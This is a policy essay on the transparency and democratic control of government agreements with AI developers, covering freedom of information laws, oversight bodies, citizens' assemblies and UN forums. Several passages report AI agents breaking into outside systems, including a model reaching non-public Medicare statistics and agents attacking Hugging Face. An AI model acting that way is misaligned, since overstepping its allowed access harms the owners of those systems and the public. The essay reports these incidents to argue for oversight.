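| The reason for each redaction, and when it will end | Challenge the secrecy itself |

None of this requires anyone to publish a working exploit or a test question, but some of it would be revealing. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the US government a share of its computing power for research. It would be useful to know how large that share is and whether the officials who receive it also judge Anthropic's models.

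Full texts can also reveal roles that headlines don't suggest. The Intercept (2026) quoted Pentagon contracts under which AI labs would help the department anticipate the risks of future models. Because the text was available, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, could object to this specific role. She questioned whether the labs were fit for it, since their own models had recently broken into other companies' networks.

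### Freedom of information in the United States

Under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency normally has 20 working days to decide on a request for records. The Act does not cover companies, Congress or the president's closest advisers. It does cover the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The CAISI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to the heads of these offices, so the public could still be able to request their records under the Act.

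FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from outsiders. Courts used to ask whether releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now generally qualifies as confidential if a company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government on a promise of privacy.

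That probably protects much of what OpenAI tells CAISI about an unreleased model, but it may not protect the clauses of their agreement. In *Detention Watch Network v. ICE* (2016), a federal judge in New York held that the government had not "obtained" contract terms from a company when the two sides had negotiated them. Other courts need not follow that ruling, but it gives a requester a good argument.

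The most relevant FOIA case concerns the framework for reviewing new models before release. On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched in July through which agencies and companies share and rank software flaws. The group said it was not seeking anything classified.

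Two of the agencies had not acknowledged the request by 1 September, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The science office had replied that it could not accept requests sent as attachments and asked the group to paste its letter into an email.

On 30 October, 12 weeks after the request, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, describes the government's index of the records in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government withheld one of them, the seven-page framework itself, under Exemption 1 (classified information), Exemption 3 (information protected by another statute) and Exemption 5 (mainly internal deliberations).

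These reasons are hard to reconcile with what officials said earlier. In August a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified some of it since, or the official may have been speaking loosely. But a finished policy that officials have shared with companies, as the complaint alleges, hardly looks like an internal deliberation. FOIA also requires agencies to release whatever they can separate from the parts they may withhold, and the government claimed it could separate nothing in the 60 pages. If the group contests this, a judge can read the pages in private and decide.

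The secrecy also meant that Congress had to consider extending liability protections for a programme whose terms nobody had published. GOLD EAGLE relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and those protections were due to lapse on 30 September. A senior official said that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

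### Advisers and foreign partners

FOIA depends on someone asking the right agency for the right document. Two other American laws require disclosure without a request, but each leaves out most agreements with American AI companies.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses for advice, if they include people from outside the federal government. Each group must have a charter and a fair balance of views. It must normally announce its meetings 15 days ahead, open them to the public and keep minutes, although officials can close a session that deals with classified information or trade secrets.

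Courts have interpreted the Act narrowly. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington distinguished an organised committee from a group of individuals who each give their own opinion, so a single White House lunch with AI executives probably falls outside the Act. The Act would be more likely to apply if officials met the same six companies every month and asked them for joint recommendations. The regular safety meetings planned under the White House accord could become similar to this, unless the companies hold them without the government.

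The Case-Zablocki Act, also from 1972, originally required the State Department to send Congress the binding international agreements that presidents made without the Senate. Presidents could avoid this requirement by making non-binding deals. The best-known example, according to Lawfare, is probably the Obama administration's nuclear deal with Iran. In 2022 Congress extended the law to "qualifying non-binding instruments". According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), an instrument qualifies if it involves a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity, and could significantly affect American foreign policy.

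The chair or the senior opposition member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can also make a non-binding instrument qualify for reporting by writing to the secretary of state. That is an unusually strong power for a party without a majority. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used it to ask for the arrangements under which El Salvador would detain people removed from the United States, and the department included the diplomatic notes in its May report. Gregory Meeks, who questioned Kessler about the June order, could use the same power in the House to request, for example, the 2024 agreement between the American and British testing institutes, which the British government only summarised.

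The State Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), count annexes and side letters as part of the text. They also require a description of the legal authority for each instrument. That is close to what critics of AI agreements want, but three exclusions weaken it:

- **American companies.** A memorandum with France's Mistral AI could qualify, while the same memorandum with OpenAI would not.
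- **Defence and intelligence.** Non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Pentagon or an intelligence agency do not qualify, so an arrangement to share classified test results might escape the law.
- **Partly secret texts.** If a text contains any information that FOIA would exempt, the department does not publish it on its website. FOIA itself would require officials to release the rest to someone who asked. Congress still receives the whole text, with classified parts in an annex.

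Excluding American companies makes little sense for frontier AI because it leaves out most of the major developers. Congress could fix this by adding frontier developers to the list of covered parties.

Compliance has also been poor. *International Commitments* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, covers 311 agreements and instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third reached Congress late, one about five months after officials concluded it. In a sample, the department missed the deadline for putting texts online about half the time. The Congressional Research Service found that the department gave the same explanation of its legal authority for every non-binding instrument the service examined, citing the president's power to represent the nation in foreign affairs.

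The publisher of Lawfare has sued the department over late and missing publications. In August 2026 a judge let most of the case proceed, reasoning that a reader suffers an injury when officials fail to publish what a statute requires. If that reasoning holds, other readers could bring similar cases.

The department can publish quickly when it wants to. In June 2026 it released an AI declaration by members of Pax Silica, its supply-chain group, with a list of nearly three dozen signatories, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The declaration favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, which may have made it easier to publish.

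### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also gives public bodies 20 working days to answer. It covers DSIT and therefore UK AISI. Officials can withhold material if releasing it would harm commercial interests, international relations or policymaking, but they must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. They may therefore have to release material even when doing so would harm a company's commercial interests, whereas American law has no equivalent test for Exemption 4. Other British exemptions are absolute, including the one for information supplied by the intelligence agencies. A requester who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal.

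Treaties are subject to stronger parliamentary scrutiny. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, with an explanatory memorandum. The House of Commons can block ratification by repeatedly voting against it, while the House of Lords can only object and make a minister respond. The Act covers only binding agreements between states, or between states and international organisations, so it does not apply to DSIT's non-binding memoranda with AI companies.

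Britain's asylum deal with Rwanda shows how much the choice between a non-binding memorandum and a treaty affects parliamentary scrutiny. The two governments signed a memorandum in April 2022, so ministers did not have to lay it before Parliament, and a Lords committee criticised them for choosing that form. After the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful, the government replaced the memorandum with a treaty in December 2023. The Lords examined the treaty and voted to delay ratification until more safeguards were in place. The government ratified it anyway, but first had to defend it in Parliament.

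In the EU, a 2001 regulation gives citizens and residents a right to see documents held by the Commission, the Council and the Parliament. The institutions have 15 working days to reply and can extend that once. They can withhold documents to protect international relations. They can also withhold them to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. They should release the parts of a document that no exception covers.

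A right to request documents is of little use if officials don't keep them. In 2022 a New York Times journalist requested text messages that Ursula von der Leyen and the head of Pfizer had exchanged while the EU was buying vaccines. The Commission said it had none. The EU's General Court ruled in May 2025 that the Commission had not given a plausible explanation for not having them, but the newspaper did not get the messages. Anyone asking what von der Leyen discussed with AI executives at Évian could have the same problem.

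### Évian and Paris, law by law

The table shows how these laws would apply to the Évian lunch and the Paris Call if someone had sent each request the day after the event. The dates are deadlines for a first answer, which officials can often extend.

| Law | Évian lunch, 17 June 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US FOIA | Requests to Commerce, the Treasury or the State Department for briefings and notes; answer due 20 July | Requests to the Treasury for Scott Bessent's papers; answer due 10 December |
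| US Federal Advisory Committee Act | Nothing, because Macron convened the group | Nothing, for the same reason |
| US Case-Zablocki Act | Nothing, unless officials finalised an understanding with a foreign party | Nothing, because the United States did not sign |
| UK Freedom of Information Act | Requests to the Cabinet Office; answer due 17 July | Requests to the Cabinet Office; answer due 9 December |
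| UK treaty-laying Act | Nothing, because there was no treaty | Nothing, because it is not a treaty and Britain did not sign |
| EU access regulation | Requests to the Commission or the European Council; answer due 9 July | Only papers the institutions happen to hold, since they were not on the guest list; answer due 1 December |

A request under the freedom of information laws could produce a briefing paper, a seating plan or an official's note, with passages on foreign relations blacked out, but not the executives' own notes or a record of a conversation that no official wrote down.

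Signing an agreement at Évian could have triggered disclosure deadlines. Suppose Howard Lutnick and a Canadian minister had signed a one-page memorandum on "trusted partners" over lunch, to take effect at once. If the memorandum could significantly affect foreign policy, Lutnick's department would have had to send it to the State Department by 2 July. Congress would have received it by 31 July, and the public could have read it by 15 October.

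Governments might not have to disclose a non-binding agreement if they make it orally. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Case-Zablocki Act expressly requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but does not appear to require this for non-binding ones. This gives officials an incentive to keep sensitive understandings oral. Mark Carney's reported support for a US-led coalition is the kind of remark that the requirement appears not to cover.

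The G7's published texts raise less concern. The State Department's rules usually exempt a non-binding text from a forum such as the G20 if the participants publish it within 30 days. The exemption would probably have covered the Paris Call if Bessent had signed it.

The laws in the table cover almost none of the governments that did sign the Call. The EU regulation covers the Union's institutions, so anyone who wants the French, Dutch or Finnish files must use national law. France organised the talks and probably has the best records, but its access law protects foreign policy. Finland might be worth trying first, because its tradition of open records goes back to 1766, when it was part of Sweden.

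### How outsiders can examine secrets

Some material, particularly the details of dangerous capabilities, will have to stay secret for a time. Governments already have several ways to let independent reviewers examine secret material, and these have had mixed results.

In the 1970s, the US Congress set up intelligence committees whose members can read classified files. The Senate's committee investigated the CIA's secret detention and interrogation programme and in 2014 published a summary of more than 500 pages, which found that the agency had repeatedly misled its overseers. But the CIA had begun the programme in 2002 and did not brief the full committee until September 2006, on the day President Bush revealed it publicly. A committee for AI agreements would need to receive each agreement and test report automatically, because its members cannot ask about documents they don't know exist.

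An oversight body would also need some control over the publication of its reports. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, seven months after a general election.

Independent reviewers can go into more detail than busy legislators. In 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. With access to classified evidence, its members found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. However, the board's work followed Edward Snowden's leak of the programme's existence. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it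 without a quorum. Reviewers of AI agreements would therefore need protection from dismissal.

The closest precedent for testing a company's technology is probably the Huawei centre in Banbury, England. Security-cleared staff began examining the Chinese company's source code there in 2010, at Huawei's expense. An oversight board led by a senior British cybersecurity official published yearly summaries. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks, and in 2019 it described serious faults in how Huawei wrote software. The board let members of Parliament and phone companies know how bad the problem was without giving attackers instructions for exploiting it.

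Huawei was slow to fix the faults, and the government's decision in 2020 to remove the company from 5G networks followed new American sanctions. The summaries were therefore more useful for informing the public than for getting the company to change. CAISI could publish similar summaries for each model it tests and say whether the developer accepted its advice.

Security researchers often delay publishing the flaws they find. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, generally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. By Google's own count, companies had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that the team reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. Testers could use a similar deadline for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. It would work much less well for weapons-related findings, because a developer can't fix the biological vulnerabilities that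 a weapon would exploit.

### Would disclosure silence people or drive companies away?

Officials and executives may speak less freely if they expect the public to read what they say. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve. Until 1993, most members of its interest-rate committee did not know that staff were keeping verbatim records of their meetings. The Fed then began publishing the transcripts after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared the discussions before and after the change. Less experienced members joined in less freely and were more likely to conform, but they also came better prepared. The researchers thought the benefits were probably larger than the harms.

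The worry about candour is justified, but it is mainly an argument against publishing transcripts. A record of who attended the Évian lunch, which proposals they discussed and any decisions they made would be enough to question a minister, and would still let a prime minister think aloud.

Experience in aviation supports the worry about participation. In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots distrusted an agency that could punish them. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976, removed identifying details and published the lessons. The system has since received more than two million reports, although reporting also gives pilots some protection from penalties.

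AI regulators could copy this for engineers who report problems. It would work less well for companies, because there are so few frontier developers. An anonymous account of an AI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the news.

Other evidence suggests that companies can tolerate a lot of publicity. Huawei kept paying for the Banbury centre after the board criticised it, presumably because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. Three more developers signed memoranda with DSIT after it had published Anthropic's, although those texts contain few details about testing. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two outside organisations to investigate. It published a 37-page technical report on the same day that they published their own analysis, within about six weeks of the discovery. This shows that a developer can describe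 a serious failure in detail and keep operating, but OpenAI chose to publish under heavy public pressure, so its example doesn't prove that every company would accept a legal duty to do so.

Secrecy can also discourage participation. On the day officials briefed selected companies on the review framework, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that uninvited firms might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Publishing the seven-page document would have made that decision easier.

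## What democratic control would require

Disclosure alone does not give anyone control over a decision. Publishing the White House's testing framework would have let smaller developers read its terms, but not change them. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's stock market listing. The company warned in its filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", and still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors who disliked the warning could decline to invest, but a patient whose hospital such a model might disrupt had no similar choice.

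*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that the public must be able to contest decisions about AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. So it matters who decides, how they settle disagreements, and how they account for the result.

### Seven ways to control an agreement

The table applies the main means of control to a testing agreement between OpenAI and CAISI.

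| Means | Who could use it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by statute | Congress | Let officials sign only agreements that meet conditions in the law |
| Delegation with set standards | Congress sets the standards and CAISI works out the details | Make testers cover named dangers, such as help with biological weapons |
| Public comment | Anyone, once a law or the agency opens a draft | Let hospitals and smaller developers object before the signing |
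| Legislative hearings | Committees of Congress | Make officials and executives explain what the tests found |
| Expiry date | Congress, or the two parties | End the agreement unless someone makes a case for renewing it |
| Judicial review | People or companies that the agreement harms | Strike down a term that exceeds CAISI's powers |
| Sanctions | A regulator or court acting under a statute | Fine OpenAI for withholding a model |

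American law already applies several of these controls to one kind of deal between companies and the executive. When the Justice Department settles an antitrust lawsuit, the Tunney Act of 1974 normally requires it to publish the proposed settlement, allow 60 days for comments and respond to them. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. Congress passed the law amid suspicion that the Nixon administration had settled with the conglomerate ITT as a political favour. Judges rarely reject a settlement, but the department has to explain its decision and the company's rivals can object.

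Congress could adopt the same procedure for agreements with frontier developers and let a judge read any classified annex in private. Without a new law, officials probably don't have to consult anyone, because the general duty to take comments on federal rules doesn't cover contracts or foreign affairs.

Congress can also use its control over spending. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless the agency meets conditions set by law. A similar clause could stop the Commerce Department from spending money on any testing agreement it had not sent to Congress. Canceling an agreement after officials had signed it would be harder. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber alone cannot veto an executive decision, so Congress would need to pass a law, which the president could veto.

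Expiry dates mean that the executive loses a power if the legislature does nothing. In March 2020, for example, the FBI lost a power to collect business records under the Patriot Act because Congress had not renewed it. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind also has an end date, but ministers could sign another without asking Parliament.

Courts can do much more when a statute limits what officials may agree to. In 1994 a campaign group persuaded the English High Court that the foreign secretary had unlawfully used aid money for the Pergau dam in Malaysia, because the law allowed aid only for certain purposes and the dam was economically unsound. DSIT's memoranda with AI companies are not based on such a statute, so a judge would have little to measure them against. In the United States a challenger must also show a concrete injury of its own, which is difficult for a member of the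 public who is only worried about a model.

Governments should penalize a company only for a breach that a law or agreement defined in advance, and the company should be able to appeal. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic was a poor model because officials punished the company for refusing new terms rather than for breaking existing ones.

### What an Australian committee got from OpenAI

The clearest recent example of a legislature questioning an AI company about its conduct is a hearing in Sydney on 6 October 2026, where a joint committee of 12 Australian MPs and senators asked OpenAI about its agents' break-ins at Australian government websites, including the Medicare portal. Executives from Anthropic, Microsoft and Google also attended, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

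OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the Australian inquiry after Sam Altman declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that an unreleased model had accessed non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June. OpenAI said it had not accessed any personal health records. Kwon apologised and said the company had delayed telling the government because it wanted to understand the facts. He told the committee that staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

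The committee also got an admission that a press release would probably have left out. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That makes a strong case for mandatory reporting, because a government can't rely on its own defences to detect every breach. Kwon said OpenAI would support such a law. He also committed the company to notifying victims before it fully understood an incident, and said it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

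The committee's formal powers were weaker than the apology might suggest. Either house of the Australian Parliament can punish contempt with up to six months in prison for a person or a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company. But in practice, committees cannot force someone in California to attend. The fine is also tiny for a frontier developer. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing possible incidents, which is more than the maximum fine every hour.

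The committee cannot fine OpenAI for the break-in itself, order it to change how it trains models, or inspect computers in the United States. Members therefore had no independent way to check Kwon's statement that OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites, or Anthropic's statement that it had found none of its own. The government has more options. It set up a taskforce to investigate, and was considering whether to introduce a reporting law and whether the hack had broken existing laws.

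OpenAI probably cooperated because it wanted to keep doing business in Australia and had a reputation to repair. A company with less to lose might stay away. Mark Zuckerberg refused to appear before a British parliamentary committee in 2018, and Parliament did not penalise him.

Legislators can also use their inquiries to press ministers for a law. In September 2026 Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses of Parliament, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. By convention the government should answer the report within two months, but it does not have to introduce the bill.

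### Representative, transparent and accountable

Austin argues that any legitimate system for governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable. The means of control described so far mostly provide transparency, through publication rules, and accountability, through hearings, courts and penalties. Austin doubts that SAFA will get a public supervisor while Congress is gridlocked.

Representation is harder to arrange because Congress, the obvious representative institution, has left most of these decisions to the executive and the companies. Some reformers therefore want more ways to involve ordinary people. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists several American efforts, including a civic assembly in Snohomish, "common ground" panels in Utah, and the state programme Engaged California. These efforts are meant to bring public views into policy, but a legislature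 or agency still has to act on those views.

### What the polls can't settle

Opinion polls are a cheaper way to find out what people want. Austin's figures on federal regulation and independent safety standards come from polls by the Wall Street Journal and Quinnipiac University. The Journal's poll also found that 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

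Austin gives no sample sizes or full questions, but sampling error is unlikely to explain why 86% backed independent standards even if it meant slower development. With a random sample of only 500 people, a result like this would usually fall within about three points of the true figure. The Straits Times cites an Australian survey from August in which 44% saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity, 28% were conflicted and 10% were unsure.

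The bigger problem is that people may have understood the proposals they supported differently. Someone might favour a pause because they fear a rogue model, or because they don't want a data centre near their home. "Independent" standards could come from a federal agency, a university or a body like SAFA, and slower development is only one possible drawback. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how people judge different proposals, and that it remains unclear what sort of regulation they want and who should provide it.

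The polls undermine the claim that the public wants companies left alone. They don't show how long people want a pause to last, or whether they would still want one if China didn't join. People would need time to learn about the options and hear objections to them before answering those questions.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, thinks randomly selected citizens should do that work. Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite thousands of people, then draw members by lot from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and advocates, discuss the evidence in small groups, and vote on recommendations. Random selection makes it hard for a company to fill the assembly with its supporters, though people who refuse may differ from those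 who accept.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, apply the idea to the race between AI developers. They compare the race to a "stag hunt", a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate will settle for the hare.

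A lab may slow down voluntarily if it trusts its rival to do the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab values a shared slowdown at 4, racing ahead at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will slow down too, slowing down is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average, less than the 3 from racing, so the lab races. At 90%, slowing down is worth 3.6, so the lab slows down. The two options are worth the same at 75%, and above that the lab does better by slowing down.

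Landemore and Tang therefore want both verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Outside evaluators inside the labs could provide some of the verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust these evaluators if the labs hire them and choose the risk thresholds. The credible witness would be an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

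The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. Suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, because the winner would gain a lasting lead over everyone else. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so reassurance would not be enough and someone would have to impose penalties. Some people in Washington and Beijing probably do see the race that way. An assembly might still change their minds about the value of winning, but that is more ambitious than acting as a witness.

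An assembly would also need a clear mandate, since its members won't learn to evaluate a frontier model in a few weekends of study. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that members could set limits for officials before an emergency and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Both are sensible tasks for non-experts. Before the June order, for example, an assembly might have recommended letting the Commerce Department suspend a model for five days on secret evidence, provided it then published a summary or lifted the order. Members could have made that recommendation without knowing how the bypass worked.

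### Landemore's faster plan

Landemore had called for a global assembly, together with Tang and Andrew Sorota, before the recent dispute over pace. The three were already making the case for random selection in 2023, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. But a process in many countries takes years. In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a quicker plan in three stages:

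1. AI companies would use chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it must never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People would discuss and correct the draft in online groups, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly. The United Nations would convene it, and it could approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

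The companies have run smaller exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, which made the model's outputs less biased in some areas. Meta held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public views, but Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

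The first stage lacks the independence that Landemore and Tang demanded a month later, since the companies would ask the questions and their models would summarise the answers. Landemore accepts that such a draft would have limited legitimacy. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with the average person in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme. Publishing the questions and letting universities analyse the raw answers would help, but only if the companies agreed to protect users' privacy and give up control over the summary.

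The assembly's final text would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite although no court can enforce it. She also suggests that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint research or chip supplies. Governments would have to impose some of those penalties, so the assembly would still depend on the institutions whose failure it was meant to remedy.

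### How past assemblies have fared

The OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*. They have dealt with subjects as difficult as abortion and drug policy, so ordinary people can handle complicated evidence. The assemblies' influence on policy has varied much more.

| Assembly | Members | Approximate cost | Main recommendations | What followed |
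|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 | 160 and a chair | C$5.5 million | A new voting system | 57.7% of voters supported it in 2005, below the 60% required |
| Ireland, 2016–18 | 99 and a chair | €2 million for five subjects | On abortion, to end the near-total constitutional ban | 66% of voters agreed in 2018; little came of its advice on fixed-term parliaments |
| France, 2019–20 | 150 | €5.4 million | 149 proposals on climate change | The government adopted few of them unchanged |

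President Macron had promised to pass on the French proposals "without filter", but immediately rejected three of them. The environmental news site Reporterre later found that the government had adopted only about 10% of the proposals in full. Counts that include weakened versions are much higher. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of about 3 out of 10.

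The Irish assembly had more effect on abortion because politicians acted on its advice and held a referendum. The assembly's cost was small for a national government and would be trivial for a company that spends half a million dollars a day checking logs.

The nearest precedent for frontier AI comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents argued in 1976 over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for combining the DNA of different species. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes the city's review board, whose members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards, which the city made law in 1977. Observer credits the clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry, though the presence of Harvard and MIT surely helped.

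Cambridge shows that non-experts can judge a dangerous technology, but it did not test random selection, because city officials appointed the board's members. The board also had a great advantage over a global assembly. The laboratory was in Cambridge, so the city council could regulate it, whereas no council has authority over every frontier developer.

There is some evidence from Europe that assemblies can work across borders. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by a supporter of assemblies, counts ten EU panels with about 2,000 randomly selected citizens. In 2021, 100 people from around the world met by video in a Global Assembly on climate change, which presented its declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The assembly had no formal role in the negotiations, and governments largely ignored it.

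A global AI assembly that matched the world's population would have about four Americans and 17 Chinese among 100 members. The US government would be unlikely to let such a body decide how fast American companies develop AI, and the Chinese government might not let its citizens speak freely. These obstacles are practical, but they affect the two countries whose cooperation matters most.

Some critics reject the approach itself. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* argues that Landemore's wider case for replacing elected politicians would make democracy undemocratic. *AI and Democratic Publics* favours studying the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour over temporary assemblies. The first objection is strong when an assembly makes the final decision, because voters can't remove its members, but much weaker when the assembly advises a legislature that must vote on its recommendations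 or explain why it won't.

An advisory assembly can still end up being just for show. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* calls it "participation-washing" when institutions invite people to speak but keep full control over the outcome. Setting a deadline for a public reply and letting the assembly choose its own witnesses would each make participation-washing harder.

### Countries that import their AI

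Most countries have no frontier developer to summon or regulate. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* reports that Africa has about 18% of the world's people but an estimated 0.6% of its data centre capacity. Some countries that import AI are writing rules for its use at home. Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* reports that the Dominican Republic is writing a code of ethics with civil society, that Colombian academics and campaigners are drafting a bill, and that Nigeria has promised an inclusive process. These efforts do not let a country delay a release in San Francisco. A smaller and poorer market might get only a letter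 from a developer, whereas Australia could get a senior executive to fly in and apologise.

In 2026, the two main forums for decisions about development were the G7 and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the Dialogue, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first session in July.

| | G7 at Évian | UN Global Dialogue in Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with a seat | Seven members and five guests, plus the EU | All 193 UN members |
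| How others could contribute | By invitation from France | Six months of consultations |
| Power over developers | None of its own | None |
| Next meeting | 2027, under an American presidency | New York, May 2027, with no mandate for later sessions |

The Dialogue is the fairer forum. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN designed it to give more say over AI's rules to the countries most exposed to its effects, which have had the least. Its consultations also showed that governments prioritized capacity-building, such as training regulators and building infrastructure, while most other groups prioritized safety. A meeting of rich countries might miss this difference.

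But giving every government a seat does not ensure that every person is represented. Many of the 193 governments did not win a free election, and a small island state has one seat, just as India does. A citizen of an authoritarian country may find that neither Washington nor her own UN delegation represents her.

The G7 has more influence because its members include the country with most of the frontier developers. The United States does not want the UN to take over this role. In February 2026 it forced a vote on the scientific panel's 40 members and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Winning the vote gave the other countries no control over American companies.

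China is building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to create it, but no Western country and few African ones were involved. Experts who met with Tanner and colleagues thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. Countries that import AI might gain some bargaining power from having two rival suppliers, although neither has offered them a vote on what it builds.

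*The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) proposes giving the Dialogue a few workstreams with named leaders, a reporting cycle and a formal way to submit evidence. It suggests learning from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members question each other about human rights. Under a similar procedure for AI, Kenya could ask the United States why a developer had released a model despite a bad test result. The United States might not attend, since it boycotted its own human rights review in November 2025, but its absence would at least be public.

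The Dialogue could also hear from people whose governments don't represent them. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, wants community assemblies around the world to feed into international meetings, and in July it published recommendations for the next session. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* argues that local discussion should inform the global forums and build support for reform at home. Community assemblies would be much cheaper than one grand assembly, but governments would still have to give their submissions time on the agenda.

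Even these modest changes need political backing. António Guterres, who championed the UN's work on AI, is stepping down as secretary-general. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical for AI governance. Member states will also have to decide whether the Dialogue continues after the New York meeting.
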